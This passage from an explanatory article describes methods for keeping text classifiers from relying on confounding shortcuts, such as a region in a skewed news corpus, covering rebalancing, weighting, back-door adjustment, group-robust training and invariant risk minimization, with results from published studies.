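The shifts in these experiments were artificial, but Landeiro and Culotta also studied two that occurred naturally. For one, they classified members of the Canadian Parliament as Liberal or Conservative from their speeches. The confounding variable was whether the speaker's party was in government.

The Liberals governed in the 36th Parliament, and the Conservatives governed in the 39th. A classifier trained on the earlier speeches could not distinguish Liberal language from the language of a governing party, because in those speeches the Liberals were always in government and the Conservatives always in opposition. Between the two parliaments, the correlation between being a Liberal and being in government went from 1 to −1, an even larger change than in the Twitter experiment.

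Landeiro and Culotta then added examples from the new parliament to the training data one at a time, retraining the classifier after each. Ordinary logistic regression was among the slowest methods to recover. With five new examples, a classifier trained on a small balanced selection of the data was 5 to 15 points ahead of all the others, and logistic regression caught up with it only when there were nearly 200. Old examples can keep a classifier relying on a shortcut for some time after conditions change. In the newsroom, adding a few hundred new stories to a corpus of 10,000 might similarly make little difference.

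### Tweets by members of Congress

The other natural shift was more gradual. Landeiro and Culotta trained classifiers to use tweets to predict whether members of the US Congress were Republicans or Democrats. The confounding variable was whether a tweet was about healthcare. The training tweets came from four-week periods in late 2013, and the test tweets came from four-week periods between January 2014 and August 2016. The two parties had equal weight in both sets, and no member appeared in both a training set and its matching test set.

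The correlation between party and healthcare changed by up to 0.4, much less than in the artificial tests. Even so, the F1 score of ordinary logistic regression fell from 0.785 with no change in correlation to 0.64 with a change of 0.4.

Other things in politics, such as the issues and the words people use for them, can change over almost three years, so healthcare may not explain the whole drop. A classifier with back-door adjustment for the topic did about as well as the ordinary one when there was no shift and around 8 points better at the largest shift. The changing link between party and healthcare therefore probably explains at least half of the 14.5-point loss.

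## Retraining a classifier to ignore the region

To stop its classifier from relying on the region, the newsroom can retrain it on a corpus in which conflict is equally common in A and B. It can get such a corpus by dropping, weighting or copying stories. Other methods leave the corpus unchanged and change how the classifier learns from it.

### Rebalancing the training data

Balancing the regions alone doesn't work, because a rule that labels every story by its region would still be 93.75 percent accurate. Balancing the categories alone gives the same accuracy, because the rule correctly labels 90 percent of conflict stories and 97.5 percent of the others. In both cases, the region still predicts the category better than the word "shelling" does.

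The newsroom has to make all four cells the same size. The two smallest have 200 stories each, so keeping 200 from every cell leaves 800 of the 10,000 stories. This also raises the share of conflict stories from 20 to 50 percent. A classifier trained on those 800 stories would give a conflict probability of 89 percent to stories with "shelling" and 18 percent to stories without it. Across the original 10,000 stories, its predicted probabilities would average 35 percent, although only 20 percent of the stories are about conflict.

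Weighting keeps every story and the original share of conflict. Each story in a cell gets the weight

p(y) × p(z) / p(y,z)

which is the share the cell would have if category and region were unrelated, divided by the share it actually has. For conflict stories from A, this is 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.18, or 0.22.

| Cell | Stories | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict, region A | 1,800 | 0.22 | 400 |
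| Other, region A | 200 | 8 | 1,600 |
| Conflict, region B | 200 | 8 | 1,600 |
| Other, region B | 7,800 | 0.82 | 6,400 |

Conflict stories now make up 20 percent of the weighted total in each region, so the region no longer helps predict whether a story is about conflict. The retrained classifier assigns a 67 percent probability of conflict to stories that contain "shelling" and 5 percent to the rest.

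Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, derive a similar weighting that also makes the regions equal within each category. For the newsroom, the weighted totals would be 1,000 conflict stories and 4,000 others from each region, the same mix as the rebalanced corpus. But each quiet story from A would need a weight of 20.

Large weights amplify the effect of labelling errors. The 400 exceptions are 4 percent of the corpus but supply 32 percent of the weight. If annotators mislabelled 1 percent of all stories at random, 78 quiet stories from B would end up in the cell for conflict stories from B and make up 28 percent of it. Checking the labels in the two small cells by hand would therefore be worthwhile.

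Retraining lowers the classifier's accuracy on the old test set from 96 to 88 percent, but raises its accuracy in the worst cell from 0 to 80 percent. On the rebalanced corpus, the retrained classifier still scores 88 percent, while the old one scores 50. A developer who looked only at the old test set would miss these gains and think the repair had failed. Tan and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that if a document's source doesn't affect a classifier, the classifier's average error stays the same when the link between source and category changes, provided the overall share of each category stays the same.

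Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much the newsroom expects the mix of stories to change. If nothing changes in B while the share of A's stories about conflict falls from 90 percent, the repaired classifier becomes more accurate than the original once that share drops below about 54 percent.

Tan and colleagues conclude that rebalancing the training data to remove the link between source and label is still a strong baseline, even with more elaborate methods available. Their toolkit includes 19 training methods, among them the kind of adversarial training that Kumar and colleagues used to reduce a classifier's reliance on topic.

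### Adding altered copies

The newsroom could also copy every story and swap region A's place names with region B's in the copy. The names from each region would then appear in 2,000 conflict stories and 8,000 others. This breaks the link to conflict only for the swapped names, so a currency or a local spelling could still reveal the region.

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, changed the content words instead. The word "free" often appeared in negative Amazon book reviews, such as one about a free book that sounded boring. Their program replaced "boring" with "interesting" and changed the label to positive. If it did this for every such review, "free" would be equally common in positive and negative reviews.

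To find words worth replacing, the program took those with large weights in an ordinary classifier. For each one, it looked for a nearly identical sentence with a different word in its place and the opposite label. A very close match usually meant that the word really determined the label.

Wang and Culotta tested the classifiers on reviews that people had edited to reverse their meaning. Training with the altered copies raised accuracy by 12 to 25 points. When people supplied about 50 important words, the resulting classifier matched one trained on 1,700 hand-edited reviews. News would be harder, since no antonym of "shelling" turns a battle report into a believable story about something else.

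### Back-door adjustment

Landeiro and Culotta keep all the documents at their original weights and add the confounding variable to the model. Their method, *back-door adjustment*, takes its formula from causal inference:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x,z) × p(z)

In training, each story gets two extra features, one for each region. The feature for its own region has the value v and the other is zero. Classifying a new story doesn't require knowing its region. The model calculates the probability of conflict once as if the story came from A and once as if it came from B, then averages the two, weighting each by its region's share of the training corpus.

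Adding the region as a feature removes the omitted-variable bias. A town's name that appeared to raise the chance of conflict by 74 percentage points should then get a coefficient near zero, because the region feature accounts for the difference.

The method also uses weight undertraining. A strong region feature reduces the weights of words associated with the region, and a larger feature value v strengthens this effect. To add 4 to the log-odds, a feature with the value 1 needs a weight of 4, which adds 16 to the penalty on squared weights. A feature with the value 10 needs a weight of only 0.4, which adds 0.16. The model can therefore attribute more to the region feature and less to the town names.

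With this formula, the newsroom's classifier would label no stories as conflict at a 50 percent threshold. A story with "shelling" has a conflict probability of 98.6 percent if it is from A and 17 percent if it is from B. A supplies a fifth of the corpus, so the average is 0.2 × 98.6 + 0.8 × 17, or 33 percent. For a story without the word, the average is 14 percent. The newsroom would have to lower the threshold to about 25 percent, and the labels would then match those of the "shelling" rule. Landeiro and Culotta's main data were evenly split by city and gender, which makes this problem less likely.

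On the tweets by people in New York and Los Angeles, adjustment with v = 10 was about 20 points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression when the link between city and gender changed a lot, and at most about 2 points less accurate when the link stayed the same. Training on equal numbers of tweets from each combination of city and gender did about as well under large changes. But on film reviews, this kind of balancing was around 10 points worse than the other methods, because so few of the films were horror that it left little training data.

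On the Canadian Parliament data, discarding old documents to leave a small balanced selection worked best at first. Adjustment did better once the researchers had added 58 members of the new parliament to the training data.

The results on Yelp reviews from Scotland and Wisconsin are the most relevant to regional skew. Adjustment produced gains of up to 15 percent when location and type of business both shifted, and it never reduced the F1 score by more than 2 percent.

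Adjusting for the wrong variable can make a classifier slightly worse. When Landeiro and Culotta replaced location with the reviewer's gender, adjustment did slightly worse than ordinary training where only the link with gender changed. The reviews contained little information about gender, so there was hardly any shortcut to remove. They suspect the extra features led the model to overfit.

A developer can choose v without waiting for a real shift. Landeiro and Culotta draw many pairs of samples from the training data, with a different link between label and confounder in each sample. They train on one sample of each pair and test on the other, then pick the v that best balances a high average score against a small spread. In their Twitter data this was 10, which gave about 15 points higher accuracy than values of 0.1 or below when the link changed a lot.

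### When the region labels contain errors

All these methods require each training story's region, which a newsroom may have to get from a program. In the study of "About" pages, the program used for this identified the correct location for about 91 percent of websites.

Suppose the program assigns the wrong region to 10 percent of stories at random. Conflict then seems to make up 63 percent of A's stories instead of 90 percent, and the correlation between region and conflict appears to be 0.64 instead of 0.875. The region feature therefore gets too little weight, and the classifier still partly uses town names as a shortcut.

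Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, measured how quickly back-door adjustment weakens as more of the confounder labels are wrong. With correct labels, adjustment raised the F1 score from 0.79 to 0.85. The spread of scores across tests was 0.028 with correct labels, 0.052 with 10 percent of them wrong, and 0.062 with 20 percent wrong.

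One remedy is to drop documents whose predicted region is uncertain, but that also discards training data. The other is to estimate the true correlation r from the observed one r′:

r = r′ × √(1 + V_error / V_region)

Here V_error is the variance of the program's errors, and V_region is the variance of the predicted regions minus V_error. In the example, V_error is 0.09 and V_region is 0.1024, so the estimate is 0.64 × 1.37, which recovers the true 0.875. A search procedure then changes individual region labels until the observed correlation is close to the estimate, and where possible keeps the labels predicted with the most confidence. In some settings, adjusting with the corrected labels worked about as well as adjusting with the true ones.

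The calculation depends on a good estimate of the program's error rate. If the program makes most of its mistakes on quiet stories from A, for example, an average error rate would give the wrong correction.

### Adjustment on clinical notes

Ding and colleagues tested adjustment on notes from the University of Washington and the MIMIC database. It raised their 0-to-1 score by 0.02 to 0.04 when the test notes went against the training pattern, but lowered it by 0.01 to 0.02 when the test notes exaggerated that pattern. Some loss is to be expected in the second case, because the old shortcut was still helping.

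Those figures are for a model that records only which words a note contains. With embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a small pretrained language model, the gain was 0.04 to 0.06, but the adjusted model was still more sensitive to the shift than the adjusted word-based one. The score Ding and colleagues used measures how well a model ranks the notes, so it would not reveal a badly placed threshold like the one in the newsroom example.

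In *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with embeddings from Llama 2, a large language model from Meta. They fitted a line to show how the score changed as the link between source and label changed, so a slope of zero would mean no effect. In one setting, the slope without adjustment was 0.012 for Llama 2 and 0.016 for the simple record of words, so pretraining on a huge amount of text had given the classifier very little protection.

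In the same setting, adjustment reduced the line's slope from 0.035 to 0.005 for Sentence-BERT, but it helped less with Llama 2. The team suggests that logistic regression may not suit embeddings like Llama 2's well. Fine-tuning the whole language model might give different results, because these experiments kept it fixed.

### Training for the worst cell

Standard training minimizes the average loss, so the 200 quiet stories from A have only 2 percent of the influence. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) instead minimizes the loss of whichever cell has the highest loss. If the classifier does worst on quiet stories from A, it can improve the objective only by doing better on those stories.

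Group DRO retrains the whole model, but retraining only the last layer may be enough. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains that layer on a small set of documents in which the shortcut doesn't hold. It relies on the earlier layers having already learned the content, as they largely had when Chew and colleagues retrained the last layer of their "book" and "movie" classifier.

Both methods require group labels for at least some documents. *Just Train Twice* doesn't use them in training. It trains a standard model, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. In the newsroom, the first classifier's mistakes would be the 400 exceptions. If it had memorised them, however, it would get them right, and there would be nothing to reweight. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) combines this kind of reweighting with retraining only the last layer.

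Zhou and Zhu compare these methods on two tasks. In toxic-comment detection, a classifier can use mentions of groups such as Muslims or women as a shortcut. In natural-language inference, it can use a negation such as "not" as a shortcut for "contradiction". The table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy. All models are versions of BERT.

| Method | Group labels used in training | Toxic comments | Inference |
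|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 92.6%, 57.4% | 82.4%, 67.9% |
| Just Train Twice | none | 91.1%, 69.3% | 78.6%, 72.6% |
| AFR | none | 89.8%, 68.7% | 81.4%, 73.4% |
| Zhou and Zhu | none | 90.0%, 70.7% | 80.7%, 75.2% |
| Group DRO | all documents | 88.9%, 69.9% | 81.4%, 77.7% |
| DFR | a small set | 87.2%, 70.1% | 82.1%, 74.7% |

Zhou and Zhu's method tries to separate the features in the last layer, favours those that seem necessary and sufficient for the label, and reweights the examples. They ran it once per task and took the results for the other methods from an earlier study, so its lead of about a point on toxic comments may not show that it is better.

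Every method raised accuracy on the worst group by more than 11 points on toxic comments, but none got it much above 70 percent. The remaining errors probably aren't all due to the shortcut. In the training data, 16 percent of comments that mentioned one of the groups were toxic, compared with 8 percent of the others, a far weaker link than the newsroom's 90 and 2.5 percent. Toxic comments are also rare, and some of the gain may come from giving the rare category more weight.

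Researchers have more recently tried to find the exceptions automatically. A newsroom might group its stories by patterns like those UNMASK finds. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a detector that flagged about twice as many examples as there were real exceptions. Retraining with extra weight on the flagged examples still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3 to 80.8 percent, while accuracy on the majority groups fell by 1 or 2 points. Giving an ordinary example extra weight does little harm, so catching most of the exceptions matters more than avoiding wrong flags. This result comes from a single run on one set of bird photographs, and the method may work less well on text.

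### Where balancing fails

How a developer balances the data can matter as much as whether they balance it. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, compared three ways to balance the categories without using group labels: dropping examples from the larger category, drawing examples from the smaller one more often, and giving the smaller one more weight in the loss.

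Drawing examples from the rare category more often and giving them more weight both worked at first on toxic comments and on a set of celebrity photographs. As training went on, worst-group accuracy collapsed to no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the models overfitted to the smallest group in the rare category because they saw the same few examples repeatedly. The newsroom's weights of 8 could cause the same collapse in a large neural network. Stopping training at the right time seems to prevent it, but choosing that time requires a validation set with enough exceptions.

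Dropping examples avoided the collapse but did harm on the bird photographs, where the larger category contained a small group of exceptions that the cut made even smaller. The newsroom's corpus has the same structure. Matching the 2,000 conflict stories would mean keeping a quarter of the 8,000 others, which would leave only 50 quiet stories from A. Conflict would then make up 97 percent of A's stories, so balancing the categories would strengthen the evidence for the shortcut in that region.

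LaBonte and colleagues suggest dropping some examples from the larger category, then drawing more often from the smaller one to make up the remaining difference. This did better than all three simple methods on the bird photographs and the toxic comments, but dropping examples alone was still best on the celebrity photographs. They also found that larger pretrained models generally had better worst-group accuracy, but only with suitable balancing.

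### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, doesn't need a region label for each story. It needs training data divided into *environments* in which the shortcut has different strengths, such as two years of news. The classifier gets a penalty for using any cue whose value changes between them. In the version that Grunenwald and colleagues tested, training minimizes

Σ_e [ R_e + λ × (dR_e/dw)² ]

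R_e is the average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number w multiplies all the classifier's scores, and the derivative is taken at w = 1. If the derivative is zero, the scores are on the best scale for that environment; otherwise, the classifier is too cautious or too confident there.

Suppose the region points to the right category for 90 percent of one year's stories and 70 percent of the next year's, while a content cue is right 80 percent of the time in both. With equal numbers of stories from each year, both cues are right 80 percent of the time and give the same average loss, 0.50, so standard training doesn't favor either one.

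The best single score for the region is 1.39 in either direction. That is too low for the first year, where the best score is 2.20, and too high for the second, where it is 0.85. The derivatives for the two years are −0.139 and +0.139, so with λ = 100 the penalty is 100 × (0.0192 + 0.0192), or 3.8. The content cue has no penalty because the same score is best in both years.

Grunenwald and colleagues used this method on the book reviews, news articles and film plots in which they had planted shortcuts. The shortcut typically matched the label 70 percent of the time in one environment and 90 percent in the other. The table shows the invariant classifiers' accuracy before and after the researchers reversed the link between shortcut and label.

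| Origin of the link | Book reviews | News topics | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label produces the feature | 76% → 67% | 77% → 80% | 79% → 73% |
| Common cause | 83% → 64% | 75% → 70% | 72% → 69% |
| Selection of documents | 79% → 72% | 88% → 84% | 72% → 70% |

In all nine tests, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than standard training before the reversal and 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate after it.

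The news articles with a selection effect are the closest to a regionally skewed news corpus, although the shortcut was article length rather than region. Most world news articles were short, for example, and most science and technology articles were long. When the link between length and topic was reversed, accuracy fell from 92.6 to 75.6 percent with standard training and from 88.1 to 83.6 percent with IRM. If accuracy changes evenly as the link weakens, IRM would be the better choice only if the link shifted more than about a third of the way to a full reversal.

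The evidence is weaker for a common cause, such as a war that brings reporters to a region. While choosing λ, Grunenwald and colleagues also ran tests with several levels of label noise. Standard training was more accurate than IRM on the shifted data in every one of these tests that involved a common cause, the opposite of the main result. They also warn that IRM fails if the common cause's effect on the category changes between environments, as it might when a war moves from A to B.

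IRM needs environments in which the link between region and label differs in strength. If the link is equally strong in both, the penalty can't distinguish the region from the content, and the method does no better than standard training. In the experiments, small differences were often enough, and larger ones generally helped more. Earlier studies that used naturally occurring environments, such as different genres of text, found little or no consistent benefit. The newsroom would do best to choose periods before and after a known change in the fighting.

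### Similar categories and familiar names

Grunenwald and colleagues also tried IRM on a link that already existed in real text. The classifier had to decide which of two professions a short biography described, with gender as the shortcut. In the training environments, 99 and 80 percent of the biographies matched the usual gender for the profession, and in the test none did. They also gave a quarter of the training biographies the wrong label, because otherwise the content predicted the profession too well for gender to be a useful shortcut.

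Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43 percent with standard training and 79 percent with IRM. For the five most similar pairs, such as physician and nurse, it rose from 28 to 72 percent. For the five least similar, such as rapper and nurse, it rose from 58 to 85 percent. The hardest pair was attorney and paralegal, where accuracy with IRM was 47 percent. A classifier that separates armed conflict from violent crime would therefore probably rely on the region more than one that separates conflict from sport.

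The film reviews with Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler were a harder test because a pretrained model may already associate those names with good or bad films. The table compares standard training with IRM at λ = 100.

| Name in the review | Standard training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 76% | 72% |
| Matches the label | 87% | 73% |
| Misleading | 57% | 67% |

IRM reduced the gap between helpful and misleading names from 30 points to under 6, but accuracy over all three conditions fell from 73.9 to 70.4 percent. A weaker penalty of 10 gave 74.5 percent but left most of the dependence on names in place.

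The strongest penalty also overcorrected on positive reviews, where the classifier did 5 points better with the misleading name than with no added name. It still did 15 points worse on negative reviews. These differences partly cancel out in the average, so a newsroom that tunes such a penalty should check conflict and non-conflict stories separately.

The best penalty depended on how common the names were. When the researchers inserted names into 25 percent of the reviews instead of 5 percent, a penalty of 50 improved overall accuracy by about a point and reduced the average harm caused by misleading names from 29 points to 11.5. A fully fine-tuned model has more trainable parameters than the single layer trained in these experiments, so it might satisfy the penalty while still using the shortcut.

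### Prompting a language model instead

A newsroom could avoid training and prompt a large language model to label each story. The model wouldn't learn from the newsroom's corpus that conflict stories come from A, but it could have learned similar associations elsewhere.

False signatures misled the models in Uluslu and colleagues' study, and a change of country made a model miss patients in Munira and Kabir's test. Both happened without any skewed set of labelled examples. The best current models are more capable than the ones in these studies and may be harder to mislead.

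A prompted model also has its own out-of-date base rates. If it associates A with war because of older news, it could overcount conflict there after the fighting stops, much as the trained classifier does. The newsroom can't correct this by reweighting its corpus, because the association didn't come from the corpus. The newsroom could remove place names before prompting, but other regional cues, such as cultural remarks, would remain.

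If the prompt includes labelled examples, the newsroom should take an equal number from each of the four cells. A random draw of 20 stories from the corpus would include, on average, fewer than one of the 400 exceptions.
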